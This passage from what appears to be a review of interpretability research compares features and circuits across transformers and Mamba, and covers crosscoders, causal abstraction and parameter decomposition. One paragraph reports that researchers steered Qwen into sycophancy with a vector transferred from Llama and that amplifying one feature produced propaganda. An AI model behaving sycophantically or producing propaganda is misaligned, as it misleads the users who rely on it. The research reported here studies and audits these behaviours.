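The best check used curve-detecting neurons that earlier researchers had found in InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves at particular angles, and some angles had no neuron. Gorton drew artificial curves with a range of angles and radii and measured each feature's response. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to the missing angles. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each direction and a third that still responded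 to both. The third feature weakened as Gorton increased the penalty on active features, which suggests that it was a product of the autoencoder's settings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many features make sense.

Such checks are hard to scale. A follow-up on the same network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), still listed automated labelling as future work. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied autoencoders to an image encoder, an image generator and a model that handles images and text, and had to develop new tests for whether the features were meaningful.

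The difference between fitting and labelling is even clearer for biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written with one letter for each of 20 types, so a protein model can treat each amino acid as a token. The fitting step then needs little change, and VFUSE uses the standard autoencoder on such a model. Labelling is harder because most readers can learn little from a list of the sequences that activate a feature most strongly. A label such as "binding site" has to come from a biologist or from a database of known protein functions.

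The sequence alone may not show the pattern that matters, because a protein folds into a three-dimensional shape, and amino acids far apart in the chain can end up next to each other. A feature that activates at five scattered amino acids might look random in the sequence but mark a single pocket in the folded protein, so a researcher also needs the protein's structure to interpret it. Databases also contain only what biologists have already discovered, so a feature that matches no entry could be an error of the autoencoder or a real pattern that nobody has described. Finding out which may take a laboratory experiment, whereas Gorton could test a curve detector by drawing more curves.

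## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Labelling a feature can take expert knowledge or a laboratory experiment, so researchers would like to do it once and reuse the result. If a transformer and a Mamba model learn the same features, a label or finding from one may hold for the other, and a simple mapping between their activations may be enough to reuse a trained tool. Otherwise, only the method transfers, and researchers have to fit the tool and label the features again for each architecture.

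### Two hypotheses about convergence

Universality is the hypothesis that "different neural networks may converge to implement similar algorithms on similar tasks" (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Universality*). Olah and colleagues introduced the idea to interpretability in 2020, when they found similar features in the early layers of different vision models. Wang, Ge and colleagues expect different architectures to share some features and circuits but not others.

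In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even between image models and text models. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the evidence for convergence comes from the way researchers measure similarity. With a fixed number of inputs, common similarity scores rise with a model's width (the length of its activation vectors), even if the two representations are unrelated. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models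 have 2,304, so the deeper models have four times as many chances of a high score by luck. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores would rise with size even if their representations didn't converge.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their texts, then recalculated the scores, repeating the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. They applied this method to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with accompanying text.

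The correction removed most of the trend in measures of overall similarity. With linear CKA, a popular measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many are the same. About 1% would be the same by chance. The models increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure.

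This work provides more evidence about size and modality than about architecture, because the language models were all transformers. It also compares whole representations, whereas a label or a steering vector depends on individual features.

### How researchers match features

To match features, researchers run the same text through two models and record where each sparse autoencoder feature is active. One way to compare two features is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one fires. Suppose one feature fires on 100 tokens and another on 80, and they share 60. Then at least one of them fires on 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 tokens, and the similarity is

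$$J=\frac{60}{120}=0.5$$

A score like this needs to be compared with the score expected by chance. If two unrelated features each fire on a random half of all tokens, both will fire on about a quarter and at least one will fire on about three quarters, so their similarity is about 0.33. If each fires on a random 1% of tokens, their similarity is about 0.005.

Jaccard similarity doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires. Pearson correlation does, so it is lower when two features fire on the same tokens but most strongly on different ones. Neither measures the features' effect on the model's output.

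### Mamba and transformers compared

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The two models have the same tokenizer, training text and residual stream width. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, then ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature most correlated with it, and these correlations averaged 0.74.

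They also measured how high this average could reasonably be. It was 0.76 when they matched Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 when they matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore comes from the autoencoders. Retraining the transformer lowers the average by another 0.05, and replacing the transformer with Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia.

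The comparison may slightly favour Mamba because it has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia model. As with the layer search above, more candidates can raise the best score.

The average also combines simple features with complex ones, which matched less closely. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple ones that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below 0.2 made no sense to a human reader. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so Wang and colleagues compared each feature's match in Mamba with its match in the second Pythia. For more than 60% of features, the Mamba match was about as good. Matching features also tended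 to sit at the same relative depth. Repeating the experiment with RWKV gave similar but slightly lower scores.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* reports that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130m align with a feature in Pythia-70m, based on one middle layer of each model and 10 million tokens from Wikipedia. But it counts two features as aligned if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.35, so two features that each fire on 100 tokens align if they share at least 52 of them. The researchers chose this cut-off after looking at the scores, and they had no chance baseline to compare it with.

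Oddly, the best-match scores of all 12,288 Mamba features fall between 0.234 and 0.412. If the models shared simple features, such as one for a particular punctuation mark, some scores should be close to 1, as they were for Wang and colleagues. Scores can fall in such a narrow range without any real matching. For example, if every Mamba feature fired on about 38% of tokens and a single Pythia feature fired on nearly all of them, every best match would score at least about 0.38.

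Pythia's dictionary was also larger, with 32,768 features. A larger dictionary offers more candidate matches, which raises the best scores, and it can make a model's features look more specific. One of the three Mamba features below the cut-off fires on slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and some capital letters in Spanish text, while its closest Pythia feature fires only on line breaks after times in tables. The paper suggests that Mamba's limited recurrent state forces it to combine unrelated patterns, but acknowledges that its smaller dictionary could also be the cause.

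At the other extreme, Sunku Mohan and colleagues state that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. They compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 small, which were trained on different text. Their autoencoder compressed 768 dimensions into 230, whereas the other two studies expanded the activations into many thousands of features. The appendix with the 5% figure does not define "transferable" and gives no figure for two models with the same architecture.

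| | Wang and colleagues | *Comparing Latent Concept Formation* | Sunku Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 small |
| Autoencoder features (Mamba, transformer) | 24,576 per layer in both | 12,288 and 32,768 | 230 |
| Test for a match | Highest correlation | Jaccard above 0.35 | Not defined |
| Baseline | Second model seed, second autoencoder seed, neurons | None | None given |
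| Result | Average of 0.74, against 0.76 for a second Pythia | 99.98% aligned | 5% transferable |

Model size probably explains little of the disagreement, since all the models are small. The results differ mainly because 99.98% and 5% measure different things, and neither has a baseline to show whether it is high or low. Wang and colleagues have by far the best evidence, because their second Pythia model lets them separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training again. On that evidence, a small Mamba and a small transformer share most of the features that autoencoders can find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the features autoencoders miss may differ more.

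Sunku Mohan and colleagues report a similarity of 0.78 between the two architectures' activations but only 0.23 between their functions. If that is right, features can fire on the same text and still have different effects, a possibility the other studies cannot rule out. Testing this would require changing matched features in both models and comparing the outputs.

### Do the circuits match too?

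Induction is the best-studied case. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a model using induction predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Potter" contains the information that "Harry" came just before it. When "Harry" appears again, an induction head uses this information to locate "Potter" and copy it as the prediction.

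Wang and colleagues looked for what does this job in Mamba using path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change can spread only along chosen connections. On random token sequences, patching the recurrent state at layer 17 lowered the logit of the correct token by 8 to 10, while patching any other layer changed it by no more than about 2.2. They then traced where the state gets its information and found that the convolution in layer 17 combines "Harry" and "Potter". The state stores the combination, and the model retrieves it at the second "Harry".

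Mamba therefore uses much the same algorithm with different parts. The timing also differs slightly, because Mamba writes the pair into its state one token after "Potter". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in indirect object identification, which agrees with Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding at layer 39 of a larger Mamba. Nobody knows why the delay occurs, given that Mamba could write the information immediately.

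Circuits can also differ between transformers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5. Every attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 saves memory with grouped-query attention, where six or seven heads share one set. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%.

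| Task | Heads disabled in Pythia | Heads disabled in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 and 28 (the smallest model could not do the task) | 2 to 6 |
| Recall of facts known to all models in the family | 50 to 135 | 1 |

For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper's text reports eight heads for factual recall, but its table reports one. The most important heads also changed between easier and harder facts in Pythia, but not in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than model size, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than researchers assume.

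There are reasons to doubt this. In Qwen2.5, disabling one set of shared keys and values affects six or seven heads, so a count of 6 could involve as many as 42 heads and is not comparable with a count of 28 in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer, so removing it may damage something the whole model relies on rather than a circuit for either task. Venkatesh found that removing a random middle-layer head did no harm, but this does not rule out a general role for the first layer. Venkatesh also notes that the two families differ in training data and tokenizer. A fair test would train matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

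### What a finding on one model supports

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats generalizing across models as a sampling problem. A psychologist who tests fifty people to learn about people in general has some idea of how those fifty relate to everyone else. An interpretability researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 has studied one combination of architecture, starting weights and training data, and the field has no agreed view of which other combinations that model represents.

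It is also unclear what would count as finding the same circuit again. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so even a retrained copy of a model has no reason to use the same head for the same job. Trott distinguishes five ways in which circuits can correspond:

- function, if their parts do the same job
- position, if they sit at a similar depth
- development, if they appear at a similar point in training
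- relation, if their parts connect to each other in the same way
- configuration, if they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations

Trott compared when and where heads that attend to the previous token develop in four sizes of Pythia, using nine random seeds per size. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strong this attention was during training. The heads' positions varied much more, so a researcher who had studied one Pythia model could have predicted when such heads would appear in another more reliably than where. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, which does not establish what the heads do for the model.

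In these terms, Mamba's induction circuit matches the transformer's in function and loosely in relation, since both first pair adjacent tokens and later retrieve the pair.

### Moving tools with a learned map

Shared features do not make tools interchangeable, because each model has its own coordinates. The model-stitching work mentioned earlier, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learns to translate between them. For a small model A and a larger model B, it fits two maps:

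$$h_B\approx h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad h_A\approx h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$$

Each map is a matrix P and an offset b. Training minimises the translation error and encourages each map to undo the other. It needs only activations from ordinary, unlabelled text.

These maps can move a whole autoencoder. Its encoder computes feature strengths as σ(h_A W + a). Replacing h_A with the translated activation from B gives

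$$\sigma\bigl(h_B(P_\downarrow W)+(b_\downarrow W+a)\bigr)$$

This is simply an encoder for B with new weights. The other map converts the decoder in the same way.

The transferred autoencoder is a poor substitute for one trained on B. On Gemma-2 9B, it left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because B has more dimensions than A, so features from A can cover only part of its space. The transferred autoencoder works better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, starting from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than starting from random weights, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. This saving assumes that an autoencoder has already been trained on A. For small autoencoders, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves.

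Chen and colleagues also found that in GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Some features for meaning transferred very well, while others hardly transferred at all. The larger model may use its extra dimensions to represent more specific meanings that the smaller one doesn't.

Steering vectors are easier to transfer between models because they are single directions, and because they are differences between averages, so the offset b cancels and only the matrix P matters. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that change the language of a response between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For some languages, the transferred vector worked as well as one made on the target model. For others it did almost nothing, and few languages fell in between. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting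 instructions transferred less well.

Other researchers have had similar results between sizes of one family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also uses a learned map from a small model's activations to a large one's, although its formula adds the offset to the steering vector. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead relies on similarities between the output vectors that two models assign to tokens. In most cases, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 affected the 8B version much as its own vectors did.

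All of these maps connect transformers, mostly within one family. Judging by Wang and colleagues' results, a map between Pythia and a Mamba of similar size might work about as well as one between two Pythia seeds. Testing this would take few resources, since their autoencoders already exist, the widths match and the training text is shared.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on two models at once. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from both models, represents them with one common set of features, and reconstructs both. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, so the models can have different widths. The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature. For feature *i* in models A and B, the usual measure is

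$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

If the lengths are equal, R is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If they are 9 and 1, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to A.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both models are transformers, though they come from different families and the paper calls the comparison cross-architecture. They used the features the two models share to translate steering vectors. They took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the shared features most similar to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way. They tried vectors for three behaviours and present sycophancy as the main example,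 so the work shows that transfer between families is possible, but not how often it works.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were mainly interested in features that do not transfer between models. Ordinary crosscoders are bad at finding these, because a feature reduces the training loss more if it helps to reconstruct both models' activations. They therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. In simulated data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

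Researchers found a reserved feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a reserved feature for American exceptionalism. To check that each feature was exclusive to its model, they trained a direct linear map between the models and used it to transfer the features. The transferred features did not reproduce the original behaviour. A linear map can therefore fail even between two transformers of the same size, including on the politically sensitive behaviours that an auditor might most want to check.

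The other model may still represent the concept behind an exclusive feature. Llama, for example, may encode what the Chinese Communist Party says but have no single direction that makes its answers agree with the party. The findings also varied between training runs. The party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and more specific features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in only two or three. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

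The bias towards shared features makes joint dictionaries a weak test of universality. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains one autoencoder on several vision models, notes that joint training selects for concepts that all the models represent well. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture of experts with a separately trained ordinary (dense) model and found 18,940 shared features and only 910 specific to the mixture of experts. But some of the "shared" features pointed in opposite directions in the two models, and the paper concludes that the standard training objective overestimates how much such models have in common.

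Wang and colleagues avoided this bias by training a separate autoencoder on each model and matching the features afterwards, but the separate training runs add noise.

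## Can a method that looks inside be defined for any network?

Researchers built most of the tools described so far around a particular part of a network, then adapted them for networks without that part. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still list transferability beyond transformers as an open problem. A more ambitious approach is to define a white-box method from the start in terms that fit every network. Causal abstraction does this by comparing a network with an algorithm, and parameter decomposition does it by splitting up the network's weights. Other researchers have tried to define what makes any model interpretable. None of these definitions refers to a specific architecture, but applying them to a real network still requires many of the choices they seem to avoid.

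### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network solves a task in the same way as a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In a network, the variables are neurons and the weights determine the rules, so any architecture qualifies. The algorithm, called the high-level model, has a few variables that a person can understand. The theory leaves out probability, so a researcher has to fix any random step, such as the sampling of tokens. It can describe activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and even LIME in the same terms.

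An alignment between the algorithm and the network assigns each variable in the algorithm a set of neurons and a function that translates their activations into the variable's value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result predicted in advance. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at some location L, then adds z.

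Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of S with the source value gives 9, and adding the base value of z gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, copies in the activation at L from the source run, and checks whether the output is also 12. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so an output of 12 suggests that L holds a partial sum. The hypothesis requires the two results to agree for every base input *a* and source input *a′*:

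$$C_{S\leftarrow a'}(a)=N_{L\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

Here C is the algorithm and N is the network.

One pair of inputs is not enough, and this pair is a weak test. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so swapping the sum of any two numbers gives 12. A source input of (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
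|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Finding the alignment

The definition does not specify where L is, so the researcher has to choose where in the network to look, as with a probe or a steering vector. The value may also be spread across many neurons that hold other information.

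Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger's group, handles this last problem by learning which directions to swap. If R is a matrix with *k* perpendicular columns of length 1, the new activation is

$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+RR^\top(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

This replaces the part of the base activation that lies along those *k* directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher still chooses the algorithm, the location and *k*.

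Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition task on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10 perfectly. They searched each layer for the individual numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no pair's sum fitted all the inputs, so the network does not simply compute x + y at one layer and add z at a later one.

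The best-fitting partial sum was x + y. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's attention, which gives the model access to x but not z while it processes y. That explanation would not apply to BERT, which attends in both directions. The test can be defined without reference to attention, but its result probably depends on the model's type of attention.

To describe the middle layers better, Pîslar and colleagues combined several algorithms, applying different ones to different inputs. Their method could also leave some inputs unexplained. The combined account became less accurate as it explained more inputs, so its accuracy means little without the share of inputs it covers.

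In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied one high-level model to two architectures. The networks had to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The high-level model compares matching words and phrases in the two sentences, then combines the results up a tree. A BERT model with 88% test accuracy partly followed this structure, while an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) with 46% accuracy showed no sign of it. This is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general, because the LSTM had failed to generalise beyond its training examples and had started from random weights, whereas BERT had been pretrained on ordinary text.

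### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search uses only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if non-linear maps are allowed, then under five assumptions any algorithm can fit any network perfectly, given a suitable alignment map.

The two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost, and that each possible output can be produced by some activation at every layer. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one (as texts can), that the algorithm's steps can follow the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.

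The addition example helps show why the result holds. An alignment map translates the activation into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the map's inverse translates the result back. After the swap, some coordinates come from the run on (4, 5, 6) and the rest from the run on (1, 2, 3). This mixture may not correspond to anything the network normally computes, so an unrestricted map can send it back to whichever activation makes the network output 12. The network then passes the test even if it never stores x + y.

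Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect object identification task from earlier sections. Their high-level algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

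Using a non-linear map can also reverse a finding. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, linear maps located the intermediate results in the first two layers of a small network but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps located them almost perfectly in all three. Whether a researcher concludes that the third layer still holds these results can therefore depend on the kind of map used.

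The proof is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because a map that exists may not generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing a map on unseen names, or on another change the algorithm should handle, is therefore a useful safeguard. On the same task, linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance fairly closely during the model's training, and came close to a perfect fit only once that training was complete. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no formal argument that linear maps are the right ones. They recommend using only linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly.

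That reason may hold for one architecture but not another. Sutter and colleagues' evidence for non-linear encoding includes work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. If a linear search succeeds on a transformer and fails on a recurrent network, the recurrent network may lack the variable or may encode it in a form that a linear map cannot find. Allowing a more flexible map for only the recurrent network would make the comparison unfair to the transformer. Most of the architecture-specific work in causal abstraction is therefore in the alignment, including deciding how complicated it may be.

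### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components, each meant to carry out one small part of the computation, and does not need an algorithm to start from. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each component should be simple.

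A two-by-two matrix shows why the second requirement matters:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-5\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits add up to the original matrix. Suppose the input is always a multiple of (1, 0) or of (0, 1). With the first split, each input needs only one component, because the other multiplies it by zero. With the second split, the input (0, 1) needs both, because one produces an unwanted 5 that the other must cancel. The first split therefore better describes what the matrix does.

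Braun and colleagues call the approach architecture-agnostic because every neural network has weights, whether they belong to a convolution, an attention head or a recurrence. A component has the same form as the whole set of weights, so any combination of components is a valid setting of the original network's weights. This is not true of sparse autoencoders or transcoders, which add a new network of a different shape. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that researchers have struggled to use one activation-based method for both attention and feed-forward layers, whereas both contain weight matrices. A component can also span several heads or layers if the computation does.

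In the first version of the method, each component was as large as the whole network, which made it too expensive for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, *v*, from the incoming activation and writes one direction, *u*. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

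### Testing the components

A decomposition can meet the basic requirements and still explain nothing about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for each training example, chosen to give the right output on that example, plus one more component to make the total match the original weights. Each example needs only one component, but the result is just a lookup table.

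To rule this out, they require that the unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. If the predicted importance of subcomponent *c* is *g*, its strength can take any value from *g* to 1:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

The lookup table fails because restoring the components for other examples would disturb the output. Nobody can test every combination of strengths, so the earlier method tried random ones. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also uses gradients to search for the strengths that disturb the output most.

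Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were ever used. The model used an average of 205 per token. Many subcomponents had understandable roles, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so examining one head at a time would have missed part of what they do.

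The reconstruction was good with every subcomponent switched on, but worse with only the important ones:

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A model reduced to its important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. When each method was trained with its usual objective, VPD still needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same quality of reconstruction. That advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same objective, though VPD was less sensitive to the choice of objective.

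Resistance to damaging combinations is also limited. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths, but 40.2 after 320 steps, so supposedly unimportant subcomponents could completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring total resistance would be too strict, because a long enough search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice. They do not know how much resistance is enough.

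The choice of test can change the explanation a lot. For a prompt with an unclosed angle bracket, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the closing bracket when the unimportant ones were set to their predicted strengths, but the same 14 failed completely under adversarial strengths. On a shorter version of the prompt, an explanation that passed the adversarial test needed 162 subcomponents. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the related concern that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective rather than the model's computation. It avoids the problem by interpreting individual weights directly, but this works only on models whose developers forced most weights to zero during training.

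Researchers can use the components to change the model, which is a better sign that the components are real. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons and replaced its output direction so that the model would predict a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose an easy case.

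### Does decomposition work on any architecture?

The evidence for generality is much narrower than the claim. Braun and colleagues' first version recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic version to a toy transformer that performs induction and to part of GPT-2 small. VPD then decomposed most of a small transformer language model. Researchers have also used a form of parameter decomposition on Mamba, but to measure how information flows through its layers rather than to list its mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues leave vision, multimodal and biological models to future work.

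They are optimistic about larger models, at least, and describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in an announcement that LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) released as a podcast. This seems premature, because the approach's accuracy falls rapidly under longer adversarial searches.

The optimisation still requires architecture-specific work. Adapting the stochastic method to transformers required a new loss and a new importance network that could handle sequences. In VPD, the importance network is a transformer that reads the original model's activations from all layers at once. VPD's developers suspect that a better design would give more accurate results. A diffusion model would also require deciding whether to let importance change from one denoising step to the next.

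Rank-one pieces are a natural unit for a matrix that multiplies a vector. A convolution's weights usually form a four-dimensional array, so someone has to choose how to flatten it into a matrix before "rank-one" has a meaning. In a mixture of experts, removing a subcomponent can change which experts run later, and activation patching can do the same. These problems can probably be solved, but solving them requires the kind of adaptation that an architecture-agnostic method was supposed to make unnecessary.

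Grouping the subcomponents is another difficulty. One mechanism may need subcomponents from several matrices, and the grouping method groups those that are important at the same token. But an induction head matches information at two different tokens, so its parts may never be important at the same one. A method that combined information across positions would have to account for how the architecture moves information between them.

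### Defining an interpretable model

Instead of explaining a particular network, some researchers start from a general definition of interpretability and work out what a model would need to satisfy it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if the two reach the same conclusions by their own reasoning. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's reasoning and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The definition requires, for every input *x*,

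$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))$$

For example, a model might receive two yes-or-no features of a numeral, which the user understands as "is a one" and "is red", and produce an output that the user understands as "even". For a zero that is not red, the user can translate the model's output, or translate the features and work out the answer themselves. If the two answers always match, the model is interpretable to that user.

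This definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, as implementation invariance requires. On its own, it is not a way of looking inside a network. It also takes too long to check. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, far too many to test. The paper wrongly describes this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80.

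Internal variables can shorten the check. If the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts that the model computes from the image, there are only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to check. Barbiero and colleagues prove that checking can take fewer steps than the full table exactly when the model has a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the relevant information and the translation preserves the concepts' meaning. For example, "red" can be translated as the Latin "rubrum" but not as "unum" (one). The researchers also provide a software library for building models around such concepts.

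They accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. This resembles the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted alignment maps. Allowing only translations that preserve concepts avoids this problem, but the result then depends on having the right concepts.

### From symmetries to constraints

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn a definition of this kind into a procedure for designing models. They assume a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason, and derive three requirements:

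- The model must mean the same thing by each concept as the user does.
- If the concepts stay the same, the output must stay the same.
- The model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

They express each requirement as a symmetry, meaning a property that stays the same under certain changes. For the first, they look at changes that increase a concept according to the user. Enlarging an apple in a picture, for instance, increases its size. The model's score for "size" must then rise too. If *g* is the change, *z* the input and *c* the model's score, then

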